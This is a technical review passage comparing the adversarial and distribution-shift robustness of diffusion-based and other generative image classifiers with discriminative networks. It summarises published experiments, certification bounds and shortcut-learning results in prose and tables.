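A generative classifier needs log p(x|y), but a diffusion model does not provide it directly. The model produces an image x through a long chain of small denoising steps, and the density of x is the sum of the contributions from every chain that could end at x. Nobody can compute that sum, so researchers use a lower bound on log p(x|y), as Analysis by Synthesis does for its variational autoencoders.

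To get the bound, one adds noise to x step by step and then asks, at each level, what the slightly less noisy image should look like. The model gives one answer, a Gaussian. Somebody who knew x could give a better one, also a Gaussian. If the two have the same spread, the KL divergence between them is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance. The means differ only because the predicted noise differs from the actual noise, so each divergence is a multiple of the squared error in step 3. Adding up the levels gives

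log p(x|y) ≥ C − E[ w_t ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖² ],

where ε_θ is the network's prediction, w_t is the weight of each level, E is the average over levels and noise, and C is a constant small enough to ignore.

With equal priors, Bayes' rule turns these errors into probabilities. If the weighted error is 100 for "cat" and 103 for "dog", and there are no other classes, the probability of "cat" is 1/(1 + e^(−3)), or 95%.

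The classifier therefore compares lower bounds rather than densities. This doesn't change its answer if the bound falls short by the same amount for every label, because the shortfall cancels. But if the bound falls short by 4 more for "dog" than for "cat", the classifier can answer "cat" when "dog" is more probable. People who train diffusion models also often set every weight to 1 because this gives better-looking images, and the error is then no longer exactly the bound.

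### The cost, and classifying without training

A diffusion classifier runs its network once for each combination of label and noise level. With ten labels and 1,000 noise levels, classifying one image takes 10,000 runs, and with ImageNet's 1,000 labels it takes a million. Chen and colleagues measured about 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card, compared with 0.01 seconds for an adversarially trained network. Using fewer noise levels barely affected clean accuracy but considerably reduced robust accuracy.

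The label can also be a piece of text. In 2023, Alexander Li and colleagues and, independently, Clark and Jaini turned text-to-image models into zero-shot classifiers, which need no training on the classes in question. These classifiers compare the denoising errors under captions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog". *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) describes how Li's team reduced the computation by trying 25 noisy samples under every label, then 250 under the five best. For 1,000 labels, that takes about 26,000 runs of the model instead of 250,000.

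These zero-shot classifiers performed well on images from unfamiliar sources and could match attributes to the right objects, for example by identifying which of two shapes was red. Neither team examined adversarial attacks.

### A classifier that failed on every image

Zimmermann and colleagues used a score-based model, which is closely related to the diffusion model above. Its network learns the score, the direction in which the log-density of a noisy image rises fastest. This amounts to learning which noise to remove. They trained a single model that takes the label as an additional input. They had first considered training one model per class, as Schott and colleagues had done for digits, but this leaves each model only a tenth of the data and leads to overfitting.

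They computed the density itself rather than the lower bound. This is possible, much as with a flow, because a score-based model also defines a smooth path, with no randomness, from each image to a noise code of the same size. The classifier was accurate and also modeled photographs well, at 3.11 bits per value.

Despite this, projected gradient descent fooled the classifier on all 216 test images, both with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 (eight brightness steps out of 255) and with an L2 budget of 0.5. The sample is small, but if accuracy under attack had been above about 1.4%, a sample this size would have included at least one image the classifier still got right at least 95% of the time.

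Zimmermann and colleagues also tested ordinary image damage such as blur, fog and random noise. Averaged over all kinds of damage, their classifier labelled 76.2% of images correctly, compared with 74.4% for a similar discriminative network. Without the noise tests, the figures were 75.7% and 80.2%. The classifier's overall advantage therefore came from noisy images, and removing noise is what its diffusion model was trained to do.

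They considered the explanation that a robust generative classifier may need a small code, like the eight numbers per digit in Analysis by Synthesis, whereas the code in their classifier has as many numbers as the image. The results of Chen and colleagues count against this explanation, because the classifier they built has no small code either.

### A classifier that held up

Chen and colleagues added a step to the diffusion classifier, called likelihood maximization, that adjusts the image before classifying it. The system adds noise to the image at one random level and measures how badly the diffusion model, without any label, predicts that noise. It then changes the pixels in the direction that reduces the error. It does this five times, keeping each pixel within 8/255 of its received value. Reducing the error raises a lower bound on log p(x), so the image moves towards more probable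 images, which should undo some of the attack. The limit on pixel changes has to be large enough to move the image away from where the attacker put it, but too large a limit can turn it into an image of another class.

They tested this on 512 CIFAR-10 images with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that needs no tuning. The adversarially trained networks in the table were trained with extra images generated by a diffusion model.

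| Classifier | Clean accuracy | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues | 95.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% |
| Adjustment, then an ordinary network | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Adjustment, then the diffusion classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Adversarially trained for L-infinity | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% |
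| Adversarially trained for L2 | 95.9% | 53.3% | 84.8% |

Under L-infinity, the full system scores 4.8 percentage points higher than the best adversarially trained network. Each score is based on 512 images and has a margin of error of nearly four points, so some of that lead may be due to chance. Under L2, the network trained for that norm does better than the system. The system's clearest advantage is that it is robust under both norms. The network trained for L-infinity scores 12.3 points lower than the system under L2, and the network trained for L2 scores 22.4 points lower under L-infinity.

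On CIFAR-100, the full system kept 53.1% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for the best adversarially trained network, but the test used only 128 images. On 256 ImageNet photographs, grouped into nine broad classes, its lead was less than two percentage points.

Chen and colleagues also ran an attack that bends the image slightly instead of changing the brightness of each pixel. It reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks to between 3% and 5% but left the diffusion classifier at 93.6%, the same as its clean accuracy. They interpret this as robustness to an unfamiliar threat. That may be correct, but because accuracy did not fall at all, the attack might instead be unsuited to this kind of classifier. A test with a larger budget would help to distinguish these explanations.

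They also analyse the theoretical case of an optimal diffusion model, and calculate that it gives a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. But "optimal" here means fitted perfectly to a set of images that includes the test images, whereas a real classifier is trained without them. The optimal classifier compares the input with the stored images of each class, roughly as a nearest-neighbour rule does. An attacked image is at most 1.74 away from its stored original in L2 distance (8/255 × √3,072), so finding the right class is easy.

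### Why the two results differ

| | Zimmermann and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of log p(x\|y) | The density, from one path without randomness | A lower bound, from denoising errors |
| Noise added to the input | None | Fresh noise at every level |
| Budgets | L-infinity 8/255, L2 0.5 | The same |
| Test images | 216 | 512 |
| Attack | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
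| Adjustment of the input | None | Up to 8/255 per pixel |

The budgets are identical, and neither sample is small enough to explain a gap this large. The adjustment accounts for much of the difference under L-infinity, where it raises the diffusion classifier's accuracy from 35.9% to 75.7%. It cannot account for the whole difference, because under L2 the diffusion classifier kept 77.0% accuracy without the adjustment, while the score-based classifier kept none.

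A weak attack is not an obvious explanation for that 77.0% either, because one can compute the gradients of the diffusion classifier alone directly, without approximation. The remaining possible explanation is the way each system estimates the density, including the noise that Chen and colleagues add during estimation. But the underlying models were also trained differently, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the noise.

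### What the adjustment contributes

The adjustment also protects an ordinary discriminative network, which reached 71.7% when the images were adjusted first. Most of the main reported result therefore doesn't require a generative classifier. Used this way, the adjustment is a form of diffusion purification, which cleans an image before another classifier processes it.

A second version of the adjustment averages over all noise levels at each step instead of using one random level. Both versions move the image in the same direction on average, but the second is less random. The table gives robust accuracy under L-infinity, with the full diffusion classifier in the last column. The 75.7% above is for a faster variant.

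| Adjustment before classifying | Ordinary network | Diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.9% |
| Averaged over all noise levels | 2.3% | 73.2% |
| One random noise level per step | 71.7% | 80.1% |

In the middle column, almost all of the ordinary network's protection comes from randomness. Chen and colleagues argue that the randomness smooths out the places where an attack could succeed, rather than merely confusing the attacker. In the middle row, the same adjustment protects the diffusion classifier but not the ordinary network. This is some of their best evidence that the generative classifier itself adds protection. The adjustment raises the diffusion model's estimate of the density, so it should suit a classifier that relies on the same estimates.

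All these figures are reliable only if the attack handles the adjustment properly, which is hard. The adjustment follows a gradient, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives and a lot of memory. The main attack avoids this by computing gradients as if the adjustment left the image unchanged. The system uses five adjustment steps, but Chen and colleagues could compare this shortcut with exact gradients only in a one-step version, where accuracy was 69.9% with the shortcut and 69.5% with exact gradients. That agreement is reassuring for one step, but it may not hold for five.

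They tried two other ways to get around the adjustment. In the first, the attacker looks for images that fool the classifier and already have a low denoising error, so that the adjustment would change them little. Accuracy under this attack was 77.5%. In the second, borrowed from Tramèr and colleagues, the attacker tries to give the image the same class scores as a genuine image of another class. Accuracy was 90.0%, about the same as with no attack, so the attack failed and provides little evidence about the defence.

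### How averaging over noise limits an attacker

The diffusion classifier averages its errors over many noisy copies of the input, and averaging over noise can make any classifier more stable. Randomized smoothing uses this to give a robustness guarantee. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, labels each noisy copy with a base classifier, which can be discriminative, and returns the most common label.

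The vote is stable because a small change to the input only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the attacker moves the image by an L2 distance of 0.25. The old and new clouds then overlap by about 80%, regardless of the direction of the move or the number of pixels in the image. Only the part that does not overlap can change the vote, so for any base classifier, no label's share can change by more than 20 percentage points.

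A sharper version of the argument gives the certified radius, the L2 distance within which no perturbation can change the winner:

R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here p_A is the winner's share of the vote, p_B is the runner-up's, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, R is 0.64. More noise enlarges the radius for a given vote, but it also makes the images harder to classify and the votes closer. The guarantee holds only with high probability because the shares are estimates from a finite number of copies.

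### A certified diffusion classifier

A follow-up, *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), applied this reasoning to the diffusion classifier itself, whose scores are already averages over Gaussian noise. If the network's denoised images stay within the normal brightness range, the class probabilities can change only by a limited amount per unit of L2 distance, and this limit does not grow with the number of pixels.

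The resulting guarantee holds only for small changes to the image, because it assumes that the probabilities change at the maximum rate all the way from the original image to the attacked one, which is far too pessimistic. No image can have a certified radius above 0.39 under this method, and the average was 0.156.

A vote like the one in randomized smoothing gives a larger radius, but it needs a base classifier that can label noisy images, and an ordinary diffusion classifier is designed for clean ones. Chen and colleagues therefore derived lower bounds on the density of an image that already contains noise. In their best version, the model first denoises the noisy image once, without a label, and uses the result as a stand-in for the clean original. It then adds further noise, denoises again under each label, and picks the label whose results are closest to the stand-in.

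The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is the share of test images that a method labels correctly with a guarantee that no perturbation within the given L2 radius changes the label. MACER trains a discriminative network to have large certified radii. DensePure removes noise from the input with a diffusion model and then uses a discriminative classifier.

| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
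|---|---|---|---|
| Basic randomized smoothing | 61.0% | 32.0% | 23.0% |
| MACER | 71.0% | 46.0% | 38.0% |
| DensePure | 76.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Diffusion classifier for noisy images | 82.2% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

At a radius of 0.5, the diffusion classifier has a guaranteed accuracy of 70.7%. No attack within that radius can lower its accuracy on these images below that, apart from a small chance that the estimate was unlucky. This makes it very plausible that the ordinary diffusion classifier's 77.0% accuracy at the same radius is largely genuine, although the guarantee covers a different version of the classifier.

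The guarantee supports the L-infinity results much less. A change of 8/255 in every pixel has an L2 length of 1.74, well beyond the largest radius in the table. Even an image with a certified radius of 1.0 is guaranteed only against L-infinity changes of up to about 4.6/255. The L-infinity budget allows changes more than three times as long as the L2 budget does, which helps to explain why the diffusion classifier alone kept 77.0% accuracy under L2 but only 35.9% under L-infinity.

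Certification multiplies an already large amount of computation. With 10,000 noisy copies, ten labels and 1,000 noise levels, one image takes at least 100 million runs of the network. The other methods in the table used ten times as many noisy copies, which helps them most at large radii, so the comparison at a radius of 1.0 probably puts the diffusion classifier at a slight disadvantage. Chen and colleagues also reduced the computation by using the same noisy copies for every label. The errors that all labels share then cancel out, and eight noise levels are enough to preserve clean accuracy. On a version of ImageNet with small images, they certified 46.3% at a radius of 0.25, against 37.5% for the best earlier method.

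### Class model or noise?

All the methods in that table get their guarantee from averaging over noise, and most of them end in a discriminative classifier, so the guarantee does not come from modelling the classes. The class model adds accuracy on noisy images, because a diffusion model is trained to denoise images at every noise level. This puts the diffusion classifier 11 points ahead of MACER at a radius of 0.25, but only 0.2 points ahead at 1.0. The methods also differ in the size and training of their networks, so even the larger gap does not isolate the effect of generative versus discriminative learning.

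Another approach, used in *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), is to put diffusion denoising in front of discriminative classifiers that already had robust training for smoothing.

The first paper by Chen and colleagues contains a more direct, though unplanned, test. To save computation, they changed the last layer of the diffusion model so that it predicted the noise for all ten labels in one run. With ordinary diffusion training, its predictions for different labels were nearly identical, and it classified only 60% of images correctly. They then trained the same network to predict the label, using cross-entropy. Clean accuracy rose to 82.5%, but robust accuracy was 0%. Finally, they trained the network to imitate an ordinary diffusion model. This produced the faster variant, which had 75.7% robust accuracy when combined with the adjustment.

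The cross-entropy version is nearly the discriminative half of a generative-discriminative pair, in Ng and Jordan's sense. It has the same architecture and the same noise at test time, and differs only in its training. So adding noise at test time is not enough to make a classifier robust. Chen and colleagues suggest that learning to remove noise forces a network to use robust features, and that the cross-entropy version no longer had to. It had lost the ability to denoise, and the images it generated looked like noise. Another, simpler reason may be that averaging over noise limits how fast a score can change only if the score has a limited range. A vote always has a limited range, but the denoising errors of a network that no longer denoises might not have one. The cross-entropy version also overfitted badly, which makes it an imperfect control.

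The score-based classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues used a network trained to remove noise but added no noise at test time, and it also had 0% robust accuracy. On this evidence, neither denoising training nor noise at test time protects a generative classifier by itself, but the two together give it a fair amount of robustness.

Denoising training seems to make a network's internal features somewhat robust. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trained small discriminative classifiers on the features of a frozen diffusion model and reported good robustness without adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) tested the same idea with the noise held fixed, so that randomness could not hinder the attack. The features resisted small perturbations better than those of an ordinary network, but were not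 competitive without robust training.

### A generative classifier without the noise

An image classifier from Chen, Inouye and Gao (October 2025) suggests what happens when a generative model's density is not smooth. It uses a visual autoregressive model, which converts an image into 680 tokens (entries from a fixed codebook), ordered from coarse to fine. The model predicts the tokens at each scale from those at coarser scales, and multiplying the probabilities gives p(x|y) in a single run per label. After some refinements, the classifier's accuracy came within one percentage point of a diffusion classifier's on 100 ImageNet classes, with 89 times less computation. Part of the saving comes from ruling out most labels early, since the 55 coarsest tokens are often enough to distinguish, for example, a fish from a hen.

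This density was sensitive to small random changes. Adding a little noise to the image's features before the conversion left the resulting image looking almost the same, but it changed 69% of the tokens and noticeably changed the estimated density. Averaging the density over a few noisy versions improved accuracy. The classifier also did not show the robustness to unfamiliar kinds of images that others had reported for diffusion classifiers. That robustness is different from resistance to attack, but an attacker could exploit a density that shifts under barely visible random changes. These results also suggest that the diffusion classifier's stability comes more from averaging over noise than from being generative.

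### Why an independent test is difficult

These classifiers are hard to attack fairly because their outputs are random and their gradients take a lot of computation. Zimmermann and colleagues needed about 90 minutes for one forward and backward pass through the model, so even a ten-step attack would take 15 hours. Mei, Dong and Xu (2024), in *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness*, point out that defences based on large diffusion models need so much computation that it is difficult to evaluate them fully under strong attacks. According to Huang and colleagues, RobustBench, the standard public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop at test time, because adaptive attacks often break them and testing them properly takes more care. The full system of Chen and colleagues uses both randomness and an optimisation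 loop.

Chen and colleagues checked for gradient masking. Their system's gradients are about as large as those of adversarially trained networks and point in nearly the same direction each time. On 64 images, accuracy was 68.8% whether they averaged the gradient over one, five or ten random draws. These checks make the most common failures less likely. They also attacked an earlier purification defence using exact gradients, and its robust accuracy under L-infinity fell from 71.3% to 44.5%, which shows how much a better attack can matter.

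*CLIPure* (2025) is another reason for caution. This defence cleans up an image's internal representation before classifying it, and a software setting limited the gradients available to attacks. When the researchers used an attack that needs no gradients, one variant kept only 3.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255.

A short search of preprints up to October 2026 found no independent attack on the diffusion classifier of Chen and colleagues. The closest result is in *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024), where a diffusion classifier's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 42.3% under projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.05, while every other model tested fell to 0%. This agrees with the partial robustness of the diffusion classifier alone, but the paper promotes the classifier as a defence and tests it against only two standard attacks, so it does not replace an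 attempt to break it.

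## Do the two kinds rely on different features of the input?

Generative and discriminative classifiers trained on the same data often rely on different features. A discriminative classifier can use any feature that is enough to predict the label, whereas a generative one has to model all the features. In several tests, this made generative classifiers better at handling natural changes, such as a familiar animal in an unfamiliar place. There is much less evidence that it helps against an attacker, partly because few researchers have tested the same classifiers on both natural changes and attacks.

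### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, contains very few blond men. A classifier trained on it to recognise blond hair can do well by relying partly on signs of gender, but it will then make more mistakes on blond men. Hair colour is the core feature in this task, and signs of gender are spurious features.

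*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) explains how discriminative training leads to shortcuts. Once a network can label most training examples correctly and confidently from a spurious feature, those examples add little to the loss, so training does little to make the network learn the core feature. The network then overfits to the few examples on which the shortcut fails. A generative classifier's loss also depends on how well it models the rest of the input, so learning the shortcut alone isn't enough to minimise it.

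A generative classifier can model a feature without using it to choose the label, because a feature that is equally probable under every class cancels out when the classes are compared. Li and colleagues expect a generative classifier to learn both core and spurious features, then give more weight to whichever agrees with the label more consistently.

### Five tests in which the shortcut fails

Li and colleagues used five standard benchmarks. In Waterbirds, 95% of the training images show land birds on land or waterbirds on water, and the hardest test images reverse this. CelebA is the blond-hair task. Camelyon contains tissue slides, with training slides from three hospitals and test slides from a fourth. FMoW contains satellite images, and the test images come from different years than the training images and include regions where classifiers do badly. In CivilComments, the task is to spot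 toxic comments, and mentions of particular groups of people are correlated with the label.

The researchers' generative classifiers were a diffusion model for each image task and, for the comments, a language model that receives the label before the text. The discriminative classifiers were ResNets and a Transformer. The researchers trained all the models from scratch, so differences in earlier training data could not affect the result, and tuned them without using any knowledge of the shift.

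In the table, "ordinary" is accuracy on data like the training data. "Shifted" is accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon and on the worst-affected group for the other tasks. The middle column gives the best result among three discriminative methods designed to counter shortcuts, for instance by rebalancing the training data.

| Task | Discriminative, ordinary | Discriminative, shifted | Best method against shortcuts, shifted | Generative, ordinary | Generative, shifted |
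|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did best under all five shifts, though on CelebA they led the best discriminative method by only half a point.

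A classifier can do better under a shift because it is more accurate overall, so Li and colleagues plotted shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy for many training runs. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers fell on the same line as the discriminative ones, so even the 47-point gain on Waterbirds is about what we would expect from their higher ordinary accuracy. On CelebA and CivilComments, the generative classifiers were above the line, which is better evidence that the two kinds rely on different features. The Camelyon results were too noisy to tell.

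### Ruling out model size

The diffusion model had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the smallest ResNet, so its size might have explained the results. Li and colleagues tried larger ResNets, but these did no better. On CivilComments the generative classifier was smaller, with 42 million parameters against 67 million.

They also compared the two kinds on CivilComments, using the same language model and changing only the position of the label. With the label first, the model learns p(x|y), while with the label last, it learns to predict the label from the text and can also learn p(x) by predicting the text itself.

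| What the model learns | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| p(y\|x) | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| p(x) and p(y\|x) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| p(x\|y) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Learning to model the text made a difference only when the model also used its densities to classify. But the generative classifier lost nearly 12 points of ordinary accuracy, and part of its gain on the worst group may come from calling more comments toxic. If the worst group consists of toxic comments about a minority, a lower threshold for toxicity would catch more of them and mislabel more harmless comments, even if the classifier relied on the same features.

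Li and colleagues also measured how strongly each example affected training. In the discriminative model, the gradients from examples that fit the shortcut soon vanished, while in the generative model they remained about as large as those from other examples. This fits the proposed mechanism but is weak evidence for it. A generative model can always raise the density it assigns to a training example a little further, so most of that gradient may have nothing to do with the label.

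### When the generative classifier wins and when it loses

To find out when generative classifiers avoid shortcuts, Li and colleagues used an artificial task with labels +1 and −1. The core feature has mean equal to the label and standard deviation σ. The spurious feature equals B times the label for 90% of inputs and −B times the label for the rest. About a thousand other features are pure noise. They compared unregularised logistic regression with normal discriminant analysis using a full covariance matrix.

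When σ was 0.15, discriminant analysis and logistic regression had about the same ordinary accuracy, but discriminant analysis was much more accurate on inputs where the spurious feature indicated the wrong class. With only 16 training examples, it gave that feature almost no weight. Logistic regression relied on the feature until it had thousands of examples, and also gave more weight to the noise.

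This is because discriminant analysis divides the difference between the class means by the variance, which gives the core feature a weight of 2/0.15², or about 89. With B = 1, the spurious feature has class means of ±0.8 and a variance of 0.36, so its weight is only 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4, and the core feature largely determines the prediction.

If σ rises to 0.6, the core feature's weight falls to 5.6, not much more than the spurious feature's 4.4. With unlimited data, discriminant analysis would then correctly label 63% of the inputs where the two features disagree, while logistic regression would correctly label 84%. Logistic regression does better because it gives the spurious feature its correct weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. Discriminant analysis gives it twice that weight because it treats a feature with two possible values as Gaussian. In simulations with σ = 0.6, Li and colleagues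 also found that discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data.

They then varied B and the amount of noise, using 32 training examples. When the noise features varied a lot, logistic regression overfitted to them, and the generative classifier did better on both ordinary and shifted data. When the noise features varied little, logistic regression did better on both. In between, logistic regression did better on ordinary data and the generative classifier did better on shifted data, as on CelebA and CivilComments. A generative classifier therefore resists a shortcut only if the core feature is more consistent than the shortcut.

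### Shape, texture and human errors

Texture can also act as a shortcut. Most discriminative image classifiers rely more on texture than on shape, whereas people rely more on shape. Researchers measure this with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. A classifier's shape bias is the share of its answers that name the shape, out of those that name either the shape or the texture.

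Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned three text-to-image models into classifiers. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, and Parti predicts an image piece by piece. They compared the three classifiers with people and with more than 50 other models on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs. They measured error consistency, which is how much a model and a person tend to make mistakes on the same images. It is 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree.

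| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen (generative) | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion (generative) | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti (generative) | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| ViT-22B (discriminative, very large) | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 (discriminative) | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained with added noise | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
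| ResNet-50, trained and tested with added noise | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

People had an average shape bias of 96%, so all three generative classifiers came close to human behaviour by this measure. Imagen's mistakes were also the most human-like of any model tested, but people's mistakes were still far more similar to each other's than to Imagen's.

The last two rows suggest that much of the shape bias comes from noise. Jaini and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with the kind of noise used to train diffusion models. When they also added noise at test time, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%. They suggest that noise hides fine texture and leaves the overall shape visible. But the network also became less accurate on altered images, and its errors became less like people's, so a high shape bias alone does not mean that a classifier sees as people do.

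Noise cannot explain the result for Parti, which is not a diffusion model. But Parti differs from the discriminative models in its training data and its use of text, as well as in being generative. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data, size and image resolution make the comparison imperfect. Imagen's input images were only 64 by 64 pixels, which removes some texture before classification. The choice of captions can also affect shape bias. CLIP, a network that matches images with captions but doesn't generate anything, had a shape bias of 57% with 80 captions per class and 80% with one, the number used for the generative classifiers.

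### Images on which two models disagree

Two classifiers can agree on nearly every ordinary image while using different features, so Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, built images on which such models disagree. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until one model confidently detected, for example, a 7 but no 3, while the other detected a 3 but no 7. At least one model must be wrong about such an image, and how people classify it shows which.

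In the first experiment, 30 people viewed 720 of these images and 100 ordinary MNIST digits, and rated how likely each image was to show each digit from 0 to 9. Golan and colleagues correlated these ratings with the outputs of nine models. Analysis by Synthesis, the classifier that redraws its input as each digit, predicted people's ratings best. A much simpler generative classifier, which places a Gaussian bump on each training image, came second. When two ordinary discriminative networks disagreed about an image, people usually didn't see a digit in it.

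Golan and colleagues checked whether Analysis by Synthesis did well only because it has a separate network for each digit. They gave a discriminative classifier the same structure, and it did not become more human-like. On ordinary digits alone, however, the discriminative models predicted people's ratings better than either generative model.

Analysis by Synthesis does not scale to photographs, so the second experiment, on CIFAR-10, used a hybrid called JEM-20. It is trained both to label images correctly and to assign high densities to real ones. Before classifying an image, JEM-20 adjusts the image 20 times to raise its density. JEM-20 predicted the judgements of 60 people best overall, ahead of a purely discriminative network with the same architecture. On the controversial images alone, it was not significantly better than two adversarially trained networks, which do not model densities.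 An ordinary discriminative network did best on unaltered photographs. The simple generative classifier that had come second on digits came last, so modelling densities made a classifier more human-like only when the model suited the images.

None of the models in either experiment predicted people's answers as well as other people's answers did.

### Generative classifiers that gain little

Generative classifiers are not always better than discriminative ones at classifying unfamiliar images. Chen, Inouye and Gao compared their visual autoregressive classifier with a diffusion classifier and several discriminative networks, all trained on ImageNet. They used 100 classes for most tests and 113 for ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that are hard for classifiers.

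| Classifier | ImageNet | Sketches | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (discriminative) | 92.1% | 50.3% | 37.0% | 6.8% |
| ViT-L/32 (discriminative) | 91.9% | 55.2% | 30.4% | 14.4% |
| ViT-B/16 (discriminative) | 94.2% | 52.0% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| Diffusion classifier | 90.3% | 53.7% | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| Autoregressive classifier | 89.3% | 34.0% | 24.5% | 10.0% |

Each shifted test used only about ten images per class, so gaps of two or three points may be due to chance. The diffusion classifier did well on sketches, but the autoregressive one was 16 points behind ResNet-101. On ObjectNet, both generative classifiers did worse than all three discriminative networks.

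Chen, Inouye and Gao conclude that the robustness of diffusion classifiers probably comes from learning to remove noise rather than from being generative. The results of Zimmermann and colleagues are consistent with this, since their score-based classifier's advantage on damaged images came from those damaged by random noise. Across all kinds of damage, a discriminative network trained on deliberately varied images was about 13 points more accurate than theirs. But denoising can't explain the result on CivilComments, where the generative classifier was an ordinary language model.

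### From natural changes to the worst change

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) defines a classifier's robustness to natural changes as its average accuracy over the changes it is likely to meet, and its robustness to attack as its accuracy under the worst permitted change. These two accuracies can be very different for the same classifier, even when the changes are the same size.

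Suppose a classifier gives a core feature a weight of 1 and each of 1,024 noise features a weight of 0.01. A typical input of class +1 has a score of 1. Randomly raising or lowering every feature by 0.1 changes the score by only about 0.1, because the changes to the noise features mostly cancel. An attacker who chooses the direction of each change can lower the score by 0.1 + 1,024 × 0.001, or about 1.12, which reverses the label. In the simulations by Li and colleagues, logistic regression gave the noise features more weight than discriminant analysis did, so discriminant analysis, the generative classifier, may also have been harder to attack, but they didn't test this.

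The preference for consistent features can also help the attacker. Dividing the core feature in the artificial task by 100 makes its class means ±0.01 and its standard deviation 0.0015. The feature predicts the label as well as before, and discriminant analysis relies on it just as much by giving it a weight 100 times larger. The classifier still resists the shortcut, but an attacker can now reverse the core feature by changing it by about 0.02. Like the non-robust features in photographs, a feature can predict the label consistently in natural data and still be easy for an attacker to change.

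The score-based classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues classified most damaged images correctly but no attacked ones, so robustness to damage does not guarantee robustness to attack. Neither Li and colleagues nor Jaini and colleagues attacked their classifiers, so it is unknown whether the classifiers that avoided shortcuts or relied on shape would also resist small perturbations.

There is direct evidence that discriminative networks can resist attacks and still rely on shortcuts. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten against L2 attacks and ten against L-infinity attacks. On Waterbirds, all ten L2 networks and six of the L-infinity networks lost more accuracy than ordinary networks when the background stopped matching the bird. In a similar test on ImageNet photographs,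 an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy when backgrounds were replaced with ones from random classes, and the most heavily trained L2 network lost 18.9%.

Moayeri and colleagues explain this with a linear model that predicts a number. The effect of an L2 attack on the model is proportional to the length of its weight vector. If a core and a spurious feature carry nearly the same information, putting a weight of 1 on the core feature gives a length of 1, while splitting it into two weights of 0.5 gives a length of 0.71, which reduces the attack's effect by 29%. The effect of an L-infinity attack is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 either way. Adversarial training for L-infinity therefore encourages the use of spurious features only if they are on a larger scale than the core ones, because the larger scale makes them harder to disturb. *On the Effects of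 Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) adds that L-infinity perturbations can even reduce reliance on spurious features when these are only moderately correlated with the label.

A shortcut can make a classifier more robust to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green so that the tint partly predicted the class. Networks trained on images with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate under attack, as long as the link also held in the test images.

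Networks that see more as people do are not reliably more robust to adversarial examples either. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) added noise at different levels of detail to find which levels 14 people and 76 neural networks used to recognise objects. People used a narrow band of detail, and the networks' bands were two to four times as wide. Adversarial training made the networks harder to fool but widened their bands further, making them less like human vision.

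## Can a discriminative classifier be made as robust by other means?

Adversarial training can make a discriminative classifier as robust as a generative one, at least on the standard image tests. The best adversarially trained networks now do about as well under attack on CIFAR-10 as the diffusion classifier of Chen and colleagues, and they label an image in a single run. Generative models helped them reach this level of robustness, mostly by supplying extra training images.

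### Adversarial training since 2017

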